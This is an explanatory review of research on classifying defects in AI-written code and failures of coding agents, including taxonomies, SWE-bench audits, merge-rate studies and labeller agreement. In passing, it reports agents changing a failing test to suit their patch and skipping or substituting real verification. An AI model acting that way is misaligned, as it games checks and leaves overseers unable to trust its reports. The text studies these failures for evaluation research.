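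Neighbouring categories can be hard to separate even with written definitions. Dou and colleagues give an example in which a function should join the numbers in a tuple, so that (1, 2, 3) becomes 123. A model's version multiplies the running total by ten and adds the next number. Dou and colleagues present this as a misunderstanding of the task, but the function is correct whenever each number has a single digit. It fails on inputs such as (10, 20), where it returns 120 instead of 1020, so it could equally be a Missing Corner Case under Tambon and colleagues' definitions.

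In *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code*, Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues (2024) studied 4,066 Java and Python programs that ChatGPT wrote for 2,033 tasks from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Of the programs, 2,756 were correct and 1,082 gave wrong outputs. The researchers also ran static analysers on the code. They sorted the problems into four categories: compilation and runtime errors, wrong outputs, style and maintainability, and performance and efficiency. The last two can apply to programs that pass every test.

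### The picture across 72 studies

By the time Gao and colleagues searched the literature in April 2025, there were enough studies for a survey. They selected 72 and sorted the reported bugs into eight categories:

| Category | Studies that report it |
|---|---|
| Functional bugs | 56 (78%) |
| Syntax bugs | 32 |
| Reliability bugs, such as slow code or poor handling of exceptions | 21 |
| Code style and standards | 21 |
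| System bugs, such as problems with memory or files | 19 |
| Hallucination | 9 |
| Bugs in test code | 9 |
| Unspecified | 7 |

These are counts of studies, so they reflect what researchers looked for as well as what models got wrong. The 32 studies that report syntax bugs describe only 53 specific ones, because most mention such bugs without describing them. The 21 studies of code style describe 114 specific problems. The survey leaves out studies mainly about security, so the absence of a security category doesn't mean that vulnerabilities are rare.

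The evidence also covers a narrow range of models, languages and tasks. Models from OpenAI's GPT series appear in 66 of the studies, and 61% of the studies cover Python. Studies report more kinds of bug for Codex and GPT-3.5 than for GPT-2, but Gao and colleagues warn that researchers have also studied the later models far more. Most of the studies use fairly simple tasks, so it is unclear whether the same categories would suit ordinary software development.

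### A taxonomy from commits, conversations and interviews

Tufano and colleagues looked for errors that developers had blamed on AI tools during their work. Their taxonomy draws on three sources.

The researchers searched the messages that developers attach to public code changes, known as commits, on GitHub from January 2022 to October 2025. They looked for messages that mentioned a repair, a problem, a cause and one of 17 AI tools close together, as in "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". Of the 914 candidates, 131 were no longer accessible, 68 were duplicates and 485 were false matches, such as repairs of problems that Copilot had found in human-written code. The remaining 230 were real cases.

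The next source was ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub. From 6,491 conversations, the researchers kept those that contained code, had 2 to 19 exchanges, and included an apology or admission from the model, such as "You're right!". That left 299 conversations with 1,863 exchanges, 453 of which concerned an error visible in the code.

Finally, they interviewed 17 practitioners and three researchers who use AI coding tools, and found 185 passages that described a particular kind of problem. The commits yielded 51 types of issue, the conversations added 25 and the interviews added 11, which makes 87 in total. The types form a tree with eight root categories:

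| Root category | Approximate share of cases | Examples of types |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 39% | Incorrect algorithm, missing edge case, wrong parameters |
| Build, compilation and static errors | 25% | Nonexistent function, missing import, unbalanced parentheses |
| Maintainability and readability | 12% | Duplicated code, overengineered solution |
| Configuration and infrastructure | 6% | Missing dependency, wrong library version |
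| Performance | 4% | Inefficient solution, excessive parallelism |
| Testing | 4% | Incorrect expected result, superficial coverage |
| User interface | 4% | Missing event handler, layout bug |
| Documentation | 4% | Misleading description, broken link |

The types below the broad root categories are much more specific. The invalid OpenSSL checksum, for example, falls under functional correctness, then under data modelling, parsing and handling, and finally under the type "hard-coded invalid value / placeholder". The researchers found this type in nine commits, five exchanges and one interview. None of the earlier taxonomies they examined includes it. Benchmark tasks seldom require a fact from outside the prompt, so models have little opportunity to invent one.

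In another case, a developer asked ChatGPT to add a method called `Yield` to an F# program to set all values to reasonable defaults, and the model did so correctly. The developer then asked it to extend the program to more types of data. The new version handled them but no longer contained the `Yield` methods. Tufano and colleagues class this under feature completeness, a branch of functional correctness, and half of the people they interviewed had met problems of this kind. A benchmark that tests one function in one attempt can't expose this error, because there is no earlier version to compare against.

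### How the source changes the profile

The commits and conversations give quite different pictures of the same tools:

| Type of issue | Among 230 commits | Among 453 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm or strategy | 7 (3%) | 54 (12%) |
| Nonexistent function or attribute | 15 (7%) | 47 (10%) |
| Error in parsing text | 1 (<1%) | 14 (3%) |
| Inadequate error handling | 12 (5%) | 1 (<1%) |
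| Wrong repository settings | 8 (3%) | 0 |

Wrong algorithms appeared almost eight times as often in conversations as in commits, but there were about twice as many exchanges, so the difference in share is closer to fourfold. Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong because they reject it while still talking to the model, so it never appears in the project's history.

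Repetition may also inflate the number for conversations, since the researchers counted exchanges separately and a single mistake can cause complaints in several of them. In one conversation, a program had to restore the marks that show which syllable of a word is stressed. ChatGPT's code treated the marks as punctuation and split the words at them. When the developer reported wrong results, ChatGPT adjusted the spacing and word matching, but its code still treated the marks as punctuation.

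Inadequate error handling shows the opposite pattern. A program without proper error handling may work in a quick trial and fail weeks later when a network connection drops, after the developer has committed the code. A team deciding what to check before merging code would therefore learn more from the commits, while the conversations are more useful for finding where developers lose time with a model.

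Tufano and colleagues also measured how much of their tree each of five earlier taxonomies covers. Coverage ranged from 19% for Wang and colleagues' taxonomy to 30% for Dou and colleagues'. Tambon and colleagues' ten patterns cover 25%, and *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code* covers 28%. Every earlier category fits into the new tree, but 50 of the tree's 87 types appear in none of the earlier taxonomies.

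The gap arises partly because the new tree is more detailed. The largest earlier taxonomy has 36 types, so even if each one matched a different type in the new tree, it could cover only 41% of the 87. The tasks also differ. A model that writes a single function for HumanEval can't spoil a page layout, break a link in the documentation or choose the wrong repository settings. The low coverage shows that benchmarks miss much of what developers complain about, but not that the older categories are wrong.

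It is less certain whether 87 types are enough. In the first 100 commits, the researchers found a new type every 5.9 commits on average. In the last 614, they found one every 36.1. The last round of conversations yielded one new type per 87.9 exchanges, and the interviews yielded one per 220.8 answers. This suggests that few new types were left to find.

But most of the material the researchers read contained no relevant error, so counting new types against all of it makes them look rarer than they were among real cases. If real cases were equally common in every round, the last 614 commits contained about 154 of them. Those commits yielded 17 new types, or one for every nine cases. On the same assumption, the last round of conversations yielded one new type for every 21 relevant exchanges, and the interviews that followed yielded one for every 17 relevant passages. So new types were still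 appearing at a fair rate whenever the researchers turned to a new source.

The researchers later examined 30 conversations they had excluded for being too long and found 128 further issues. At the rate of the last round, about six of these would have been of a new type, but all 128 fitted the existing tree. The tree may therefore be nearly complete for ChatGPT conversations of that period. The check didn't cover other tools or work that leaves no public record.

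### Complaints and apologies as evidence

A commit counted in this study only if a developer noticed the defect, fixed it and blamed an AI tool in the commit message. Many developers fix such defects without comment. They may also be more likely to mention Copilot when an error looks strange than when they could have made it themselves, which would exaggerate the differences between human and model errors. The amount of model-written code in the projects is also unknown, so the study can show that models invent checksums but not how often.

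A developer can also be wrong about who caused an error, or share the blame. In one message, a developer blamed a wrong function call on both Copilot and their own "poor review skills". Other messages are unclear. "Fix bugs by Cursor", for instance, could refer to bugs that the coding tool Cursor had caused or found. Tufano and colleagues counted such a case only if the repository contained evidence that the tool had caused the bugs.

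Apologies are unreliable in a different way, because a chat model may apologise to a dissatisfied user even when its code is correct. The researchers therefore required the error to be visible in the code and rejected 1,410 of the 1,863 exchanges. This should have removed most unfounded apologies.

Errors for which the model never apologised are a bigger problem. To estimate how many they had missed, the researchers read 30 conversations of suitable length that contained no apology. Two contained relevant issues, both of known types. The filters for code and apologies had removed about 3,600 conversations. If the same proportion of those contained relevant issues, the researchers missed about 240 such conversations, compared with the 299 they examined.

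The check could not find unnoticed errors either, since it still required an apology from the model or a complaint from the user. This matters most for defects that do no visible harm in normal use. None of the eight root categories is about security, although there is a large literature on security weaknesses in model-written code. A program open to command injection can work for years before an attacker tries it, and until then its developer has no reason to complain.

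### One defect under four schemes

The taxonomies also disagree about what a category should record. Here is the function with the missing helper again, without its docstring:

```python
def make_find_paths(find_paths):
    return [find_path_to_glob(x) for x in find_paths]
```

Given an empty list, it returns an empty list and nothing goes wrong. Given any path, it crashes because `find_path_to_glob` doesn't exist. Tambon and colleagues labelled this function themselves, and the definitions in the other schemes lead to the remaining labels:

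| Scheme | Category | What the category records |
|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues | Hallucinated Object | A presumed cause: the model made something up |
| Wang and colleagues | Reference error, undefined name | What is wrong in the code |
| Dou and colleagues | Runtime bug, definition missing | The symptom, and what the program lacks |
| Tufano and colleagues | Build, compilation and static errors, nonexistent function | The kind of check that could catch it |

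All four labels are reasonable, but counts based on them aren't comparable. Someone measuring how often models hallucinate would count this function under Tambon and colleagues' scheme but not under Dou and colleagues', which uses its Hallucination category for code that bears no sensible relation to the task. Gao and colleagues treat hallucination both as a separate category and as a likely cause of bugs in other categories.

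A single list of defect types often mixes symptoms, causes and corrections. Among Tambon and colleagues' patterns, Syntax Error is a symptom, Misinterpretation is a presumed cause, and Missing Corner Case indicates the correction. One defect can fit all three descriptions, which helps explain why so many programs received several labels. The polygon function, for example, is biased towards the prompt and also fails on every polygon that doesn't have four corners.

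Dou and colleagues list timeouts as runtime bugs but infinite loops and inefficient algorithms as functional bugs, although either would usually show up as a timeout. *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code* includes task difficulty in its taxonomy, which Tufano and colleagues left out of their comparison because difficulty may cause a defect but isn't one.

The choice of categories can hide a pattern, such as models sorting items without being asked. Tambon and colleagues put Codex's sorting of flags under Non-Prompted Consideration. Tufano and colleagues put Copilot's sorting of poll options under algorithm design, with quite different errors such as the mishandled stress marks. Anyone who wanted to discourage models from adding steps could count the relevant cases in the first scheme, but would have to reread every algorithm error in the second to find them.

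Recording symptom, flaw, correction and suspected cause in separate fields would avoid most of this, as the separate attributes in Orthogonal Defect Classification do. Wang and colleagues partly do this by recording meaning and location separately. They describe the labels for meaning as root causes, but "missing condition" describes what the code lacks without explaining why the model left it out.

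## Classifying the failures of coding agents in whole repositories

The schemes described so far start from finished code. A coding agent working on a repository takes dozens of steps to produce that code, and the mistake that spoiled it may have come early. To fix a bug, an agent must understand the bug report, find the right file among hundreds, edit it, check the edit and decide when to stop. It can go wrong at any of these points, and the final code often doesn't show which.

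*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy crashed on certain expressions with square roots. The error message named the line `g = a[0]` in `radsimp.py`, which failed because it tried to take the first item of an empty sequence. An automated repair tool changed `radsimp.py` to handle the error, but the fault was in another file, `sqrtdenest.py`, which should have checked its data before passing it on.

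Someone who saw only the final code would find a missing check in `sqrtdenest.py` and give it the ODC type Checking and the qualifier Missing, the same labels as for `check_dict_case`. The labels are correct, but they don't show that the tool was working on the wrong file. The defect was already in `sqrtdenest.py`, which people wrote before the run began, and the tool's mistake was to leave it there.

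In another example, Django, a framework for building websites, kept password-reset links valid after a user had changed their email address. The remedy was to include the address in the data from which Django computes the link, so that a new address makes the old link invalid. In simplified form, the tool read the address like this:

```python
email = getattr(user, 'email', '')
```

Django lets each site choose the name of this field. On a site that calls it `email_address`, the line returns an empty string whatever the address is, and old links keep working. The correct code first asks Django for the field's name. The two runs get these labels:

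| | SymPy run | Django run |
|---|---|---|
| Stage at which the run went wrong | Localization | Repair |
| Failure mode | Followed the error message to the wrong file | Fitted the patch to the case in the bug report |
| Defect in the final code | No check before a call | Fixed field name |
| ODC type | Checking | Assignment |
| ODC qualifier | Missing | Incorrect |
| ODC source | Code from before the run | Code that the tool wrote |

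Liu and colleagues assigned the stage and the failure mode, while the ODC labels follow from the correction each program still needs. Making the tool trace the empty sequence back to its origin might have prevented the SymPy failure, but it would not have helped with the Django failure, where the tool edited the right place.

### Where failed runs go wrong

Liu and colleagues took their cases from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. They studied three tools that all used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands and Tools + Claude are agents, while Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps. The three solved between 49% and 53% of the tasks. The researchers drew 150 tasks that at least one tool had failed, and two people read the record of each case. They found 342 failures and sorted them into 25 kinds, which form nine categories in three stages:

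| Stage | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Misleading issue; superficial matching | The person who reported the bug suggests a wrong fix, and the tool adopts it |
| Repair | Poor strategy; errors of detail; incomplete repair; interference from the issue | The tool makes the program ignore an error instead of removing its cause |
| Iterative verification | Failure to reproduce or verify; unproductive iteration; loss of context | The tool changes a failing test to suit its patch |

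Localization errors occurred in 51.3% of the tasks that Agentless failed. Verification errors occurred in about half of the tasks that the agents failed (49.1% for OpenHands and 51.7% for Tools + Claude), while the researchers found no verification stage in Agentless. Because all the systems used the same model, these differences must come from the software around it. A failure profile therefore describes a whole system, and attributing it to the model alone may be wrong.

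The stage at which OpenHands failed also varied with task difficulty. The verification stage accounted for 27% of its failures on easy tasks and 64% on hard ones, although the sample contained only 20 hard tasks.

Liu and colleagues also gave a second copy of the model the taxonomy's list of failure modes and had it review the agent's work. Together, the agent and reviewer solved 24 of the 108 tasks that OpenHands had failed. The researchers report no trial of a reviewer without the list, so it is unclear how much the categories contributed.

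A newer study gives a rather different picture. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, had 12 recent models add features to existing projects. A simulated user introduced requirements one after another and reported what didn't work. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 72.1% of the 61 tasks. Across all the models, 263 of 732 runs failed, and the researchers labelled each by the earliest mistake that could explain the outcome:

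| Earliest mistake | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Behaviour or interface differs from what the user asked for | 70 (26.6%) |
| The change stops the program from compiling, starting or running | 69 (26.2%) |
| New code works, but the command or page that people use doesn't call it | 57 (21.7%) |
| Parts of the program disagree about shared data | 39 (14.8%) |
| Part of the request is missing | 13 (4.9%) |
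| A later change broke something that had worked | 13 (4.9%) |
| The agent didn't find the relevant code | 1 (0.4%) |
| The agent implemented nothing relevant | 1 (0.4%) |

Only one run failed because the agent couldn't find the code. Newer models are probably better at localization, but this result doesn't show that the problem is solved. Finding where a new feature belongs is easier than finding the source of a bug. The labelling rules also differ, since Liu and colleagues could give a run several labels, while Feng and colleagues gave it one main label.

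In 198 of the 263 failures (75.3%), the agent either never tried the feature the way a user would or tested a substitute. For example, an agent's own test of an internal routine can pass while the live service still runs the old code. Feng and colleagues inspected only failed runs, so this is weaker evidence for better checking than it appears. If successful agents skipped the same check nearly as often, skipping it would explain little about why the others failed.

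The study also includes two real models that resemble the invented models A and B. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each completed 43 tasks and failed 18. Six of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were programs that no longer compiled or ran, but none of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's were. With so few failures, part of this difference could be due to chance.

None of these percentages is necessarily typical of coding agents in general. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about an earlier study, whose percentages describe the tasks, systems and permissions in that study. A company with different tools and review rules may find that other kinds of failure are more common.

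### The step that decides a run

Most runs contain several errors, so a labeller needs a rule for choosing which one to label. *AgentRx* (2026) uses the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover, and *TrajAudit* (2026) provides 102 failed repository tasks with the earliest decisive error marked in each. The rule has to account for recovery because successful agents make mistakes too. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found at least one error in 71% of successful runs.

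One study examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands in a terminal. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. An analyst who starts from the first error message will therefore often label a consequence of the decisive error instead of the error itself.

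In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2 it ran a command that should have found the repository and moved into it. The command printed nothing and left the agent outside the repository, but the agent continued as if the command had worked. It spent steps 7 to 22 writing pages in the wrong directory, and the first error message came at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

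In this run, the agent acted on an assumption it hadn't checked, which Zhao and colleagues call a false premise. False premises caused 30.7% of the failures, more than any other type. The defect is harder to label, because every page might be correct and inspecting only the pages could reveal nothing. The fix has to change where the pages are and whether version control includes them, so the closest ODC type is Build/package/merge.

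In 57.9% of the failures, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment for most of the rest. The agents in this study passed only 19% to 45% of their tasks, and current systems may fail for other reasons.

### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

All these studies used tests to identify failed runs, so they leave out runs that passed with a defective patch. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for such patches in eight C projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. They asked GPT-4o and two smaller models to reproduce 212 small changes that developers had made, 187 of them bug fixes. For each change, the model received the file, the name of the function and the developer's description,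 and had one attempt.

The researchers ran a static analyser, then the project's tests where there were any, and finally read every patch. They also followed the code through with inputs that should trigger the original bug. The results for GPT-4o in four of the projects were:

| Project | Passed the tests | Judged correct on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 56 of 56 | 10 of 75 |
| wolfSSL | 17 of 17 | 3 of 22 |
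| jansson | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Bison | 5 of 20 | 10 of 24 |

Only ten FFmpeg patches were correct, so at least 46 of the 56 that passed were wrong. Across the seven projects with tests, 124 of GPT-4o's patches passed, but the researchers judged only 60 of its patches for those projects correct, so at least 64 of the 124, or 52%, were defective. Bison had a small mismatch in the other direction. Only four of its patches had no tests, so at least one that the researchers accepted had failed the tests or not compiled.

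A test suite can miss a lot because it checks only what somebody thought to test. Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the existing tests pass both before and after the fix. They also pass if the model returns the file unchanged, which GPT-4o did in 15 cases.

Some defects would escape even a test that ran the faulty line. In jansson, a library for the JSON data format, a function released the memory holding a piece of text and then used that text in an error message. The human fix wrote the message before releasing the memory. All three models left the mistake in place. To expose it, a test would have to trigger that particular error. Even then, the message might look right because the released memory could still contain the old text.

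The static analyser reported 159 issues in GPT-4o's code and 61 in the developers' versions. But 71 of the 159 were undeclared names, syntax errors or semantic errors. The developers' code had none of these because code containing them wouldn't have been accepted. Qwen3-Coder's code had only 53 issues, largely because 44 of its patches were empty or incomplete, so a low count can mean that there was little code to analyse.

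GPT-4o is an old model and had no chance to compile its code, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the gap between passing and being correct also appears with agents. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing SWE-bench Verified patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR adds that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. Maintainers may also reject patches that work, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 52% above.

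### Tests that reject correct patches

The label "failed" can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type annotations. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For instance, a SymPy task describes one bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

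The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, though there may be more among the tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. The 2025 taxonomy used the same benchmark, and OpenHands failed 235 of the 500 tasks. If it failed all 82 faulty tasks, they would make up 35% of its failures, and some of its patches for them may have been correct. A labeller who assumes that every failed run contains a mistake will find one even in a correct patch, perhaps by recording a reasonable choice of name as an interface error.

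Passing a faulty task can also be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a parameter that the task didn't specify but that a later version of Django had introduced.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of these have tests so incomplete that they pass unfinished solutions, so the benchmark can accept bad patches as well as reject good ones. Before classifying a failure, a researcher should check whether the task's description allows what the patch does.

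### Rejected pull requests

Pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or close, provide evidence from ordinary work. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected 9,428 pull requests by five agents in popular Python projects. Maintainers had merged 7,293 of them (77%), but the rate was 90% for OpenAI Codex and 38% for Devin. These rates can't be used to rank the agents by skill, because the agents may have received different work and some users may have checked the agents' changes more carefully before submitting them.

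A closed pull request isn't necessarily defective. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected ones:

| Reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Signs of a technical failure, such as failing tests | 126 (35.7%) |
| Matters of workflow, such as a duplicate or inactivity | 110 (31.2%) |
| Unknown | 117 (33.1%) |

The share with technical failures could be anywhere from 36% to 69%, depending on what happened in the unknown cases. In the sample for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of the rejected pull requests had no clear explanation. That study also found seven rejection reasons that occurred only with agents, including excessive size and a lack of confidence in AI. A reviewer who lacks confidence in AI may reject code that is good.

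Other reasons for rejection lie outside both the code and the review. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists 14 reasons for rejecting bug fixes. In 23 cases the problem was with the agent or its provider, such as Copilot reaching its limit on requests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorts 600 rejections into four levels: the reviewer, the pull request, the code and the agent's conduct. A change sent to the wrong branch belongs to the pull request level, and a breach of the project's licence belongs to the agent's conduct. Only rejections at the code level clearly belong in a defect profile.

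Merged pull requests may also contain defects that are found only later. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for changes that had introduced bugs in 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and the same number by people. The agents' rates were similar or lower, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a maintainer would merge a patch rather than just whether it passes tests. It checks each patch against hidden tests and criteria written by a maintainer, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and the project's conventions. Some are blockers, which Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* defines as problems that would stop a maintainer from accepting the change. Cognition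 reports that the benchmark's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Scores fell for every system that Cognition lists under both versions:

| System | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
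| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

These figures are average scores, not pass rates. A patch that violates a blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. One system could reach 45% by clearing the blockers on half of the tasks and meeting 90% of the criteria on those tasks, while another could reach it by clearing them on 90% of the tasks and meeting half of the criteria. The first system would produce changes that nobody could merge five times as often as the second.

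A violated blocker counts as a defect, even if it causes no failure. For example, a change can work but ignore how the rest of the project is built, which no ordinary test would detect. Counting the blockers each system violates, by kind, would give more information about its defects than the combined score does.

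## How defects get their labels and how far to trust them

Researchers have to label defects before they can count how many fall into each category. They do this by having people read the code, using fixed rules to map an analyser's warnings to categories, or asking a language model to choose from a list. Each method produces its own kind of error, and labelling more defects doesn't make the labels more accurate.

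### Agreement beyond chance

The usual check on human labels is to have two people label the same defects separately and compare the results. Suppose two engineers label 100 defects:

| | B: Algorithm | B: Checking | B: Assignment | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Algorithm | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| A: Checking | 6 | 22 | 2 | 30 |
| A: Assignment | 4 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Total for B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

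They agree on 40 + 22 + 16 = 78 defects, but some of that agreement could be luck. Each engineer chose Algorithm half the time, so two people labelling at random in these proportions would both choose it for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of defects. They would both choose Checking for 9% and Assignment for 4%, which makes 38% in total. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.65

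A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. If each engineer had labeled 90 of the 100 defects Algorithm and the other 10 Checking, chance agreement would be 82%, and agreeing on 90 defects would give a kappa of only 0.44.

In *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998) call kappa values below 0.4 inadequate, above 0.6 good and above 0.75 excellent. These thresholds are conventions from other fields.

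Kappa in this form needs exactly one label per defect. When a defect can have several, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both people chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one person records "missing import" and "undeclared variable" and the other records only "missing import", the index is 1/2. The index doesn't correct for agreement by chance, so a Jaccard index of 0.8 is weaker evidence than a kappa of 0.8. Neither measure can reveal a mistake that both people make.

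### Do people choose the same ODC type?

El Emam and Wieczorek tested an adapted version of Orthogonal Defect Classification on real inspections at a German company. Inspectors worked in pairs. Both read the same code, and each classified the defects they had found before meeting the other. Agreement between the two inspectors reached a kappa of 0.66 in one pair and 0.82 in another.

These results come from the 140 of 605 defects that both inspectors in a pair found. The researchers simulated labels for the rest, and kappa almost never fell as low as 0.6. But the simulation assumed that inspectors would label the defects they had missed much as they labelled the others, so it couldn't show whether the missed ones were harder to classify.

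The company had also dropped the Algorithm type, because a commercial library supplied most of the program's algorithms. That probably made classification easier, since students in a later experiment agreed least about Algorithm defects. In *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification* (2006), Falessi and Cantone gave 112 second-year students six hours of training, then asked them to classify the planted defects in 24 short pieces of Java and C++, with one defect and its correction in each. On average, 69% of the labels for a defect matched its most popular label. The figure was 48% when that label was Algorithm, 54% when it was Interface, and at least 75% for each of the other four types.

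When students most often chose Checking for a defect, most of those who disagreed chose Algorithm. The choice between these two types also arises in `check_dict_case`, which Gao and colleagues matched to Algorithm although its fix adds a check. Students also confused Assignment, Algorithm and Interface with one another. They rarely felt unsure, giving exactly one label in 97% of cases, so asking them to mark doubtful cases would have revealed little of the disagreement.

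Students seemed to agree much more when their training included similar examples. For defects unlike any in the training, 54% of labels matched the most common label for the defect, and two randomly chosen students disagreed 60% of the time. For defects with at least two similar examples, the figures were 89% and 17%. Falessi and Cantone expect experts to agree almost completely, but they didn't test any. The two groups contained different defects, so some of the improvement may be due to easier defects. The experiment also had no answer key, so it measured consensus rather than accuracy.

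Some defects in model-written code are new. The first time a labeller sees a checksum that the model made up, they may have no example to compare it with, much like the students facing an unfamiliar defect.

### Agreement when the categories are still changing

In open coding, the labellers create the categories as they read, which makes agreement harder to measure. Tambon and colleagues had two people independently code 10% of their sample as a pilot, and the team discussed every conflict until all agreed. They report no kappa for their ten bug patterns because there was no fixed list of labels and a program could have any number of them. Agreement after discussion shows that the team could settle its differences, but another team might still have arrived at different labels.

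Tufano and colleagues do report how often their assessors agreed before discussion. On whether a commit really fixed a problem caused by AI, kappa was 0.76, and the equivalent figure for conversations was 0.70. But that was a yes-or-no question. Agreement about the type of problem was much lower:

| Agreement before discussion | Commits | Conversations | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical sets of labels | 40% | 42% | 40% |
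| At least one specific type in common | 44% | 47% | 57% |
| Same root category | 65% | 76% | 81% |

The researchers considered kappa unsuitable for these labels because two assessors could give the same commit different but valid labels. We can still roughly adjust for chance. If assessors picked root categories at random, in the proportions of the finished taxonomy, they would agree about a quarter of the time, so 65% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5.

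The published labels should be better than these first attempts. Assessors were still inventing and merging categories, so some disagreements were only about names. Two other researchers reviewed each disagreement, and the team revisited older labels whenever a new one overlapped with them. In 84% of commits, the final labels matched those of at least one original assessor, and 12% needed a new or refined label. Even so, the root categories are safer to rely on than the 87 specific types. For example, another team might well have found six or twelve commits with invalid fixed values instead of nine.

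### From warnings to categories

People can judge whether code does what its author wanted, but they can't read hundreds of thousands of functions. Improta and colleagues compared 787,562 human-written functions with model-written versions, so they assigned ODC types to the analysers' rules instead of to individual defects. Each warning includes the name of its rule, which a table converts into an ODC type.

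To build the table, one researcher assigned each of 834 rules to a type according to the correction it implied. For instance, the Python rule `used-before-assignment` was classed as Assignment, and a C rule about misreading a function's return value as Interface. Two other researchers reviewed the assignments, and the three discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They report no kappa statistic for their agreement. For security, the researchers used the analyser Semgrep, whose maintainers had already given each rule a Common Weakness Enumeration number.

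Once the table exists, the same code always gets the same label. But no rule can detect that a function does something other than what its docstring describes, and a category can contain only defects that the rules check for. Timing has 1 rule in Python, 11 in Java and 19 in C, while Interface has 113 in Python and 12 in Java. If the share of these types differs between languages, the difference may therefore come more from the analysers than from the code.

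The table also gives some similar flaws different labels. A warning about an unused function parameter counts as Assignment in Python but as Function/Class/Object in C. Either label is defensible, because an ODC type depends on the correction and nobody has corrected these functions. The correction might be to remove the parameter or to add the code that should have used it. But Assignment then covers different flaws in Python and C, so its defects are not directly comparable across the two languages.

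### When one rule makes a category

In Python, a name that begins with an underscore marks something meant for internal use. Pylint, the analyser that Improta and colleagues used for Python, warns when code outside a class uses such a name:

```python
total = account._balance
```

Using `_balance` outside its class can be a mistake, because the class's author may rename it without notice. But developers who maintain both pieces of code often do it on purpose. The rule that flags it, `protected-access`, produced 202,259 of the 429,247 warnings about human-written Python, or 47%. Interface defects make up more than 56% of the human total with the rule and less than a fifth without it. Whether human Python suffers mainly from Interface defects therefore depends on whether breaking a naming convention counts as a defect.

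An even more extreme case comes from Clang-Tidy, the analyser for C. One of its checks warns about neighbouring parameters of the same type, as in this function:

```c
void resize(Image *image, int width, int height)
```

Calling `resize` with the height first would be a real Interface defect, but the warning appears even if every call is correct. This check produces 96.2% of the Interface warnings for human-written C, 94.1% for OpenAI's gpt-oss, 88.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 55.5% for DeepSeek-Coder. The researchers also gave each model the human function's signature, the line that lists its parameters, so a model that copied it as intended would get the same warning as the human author, whatever code it wrote in the function body.

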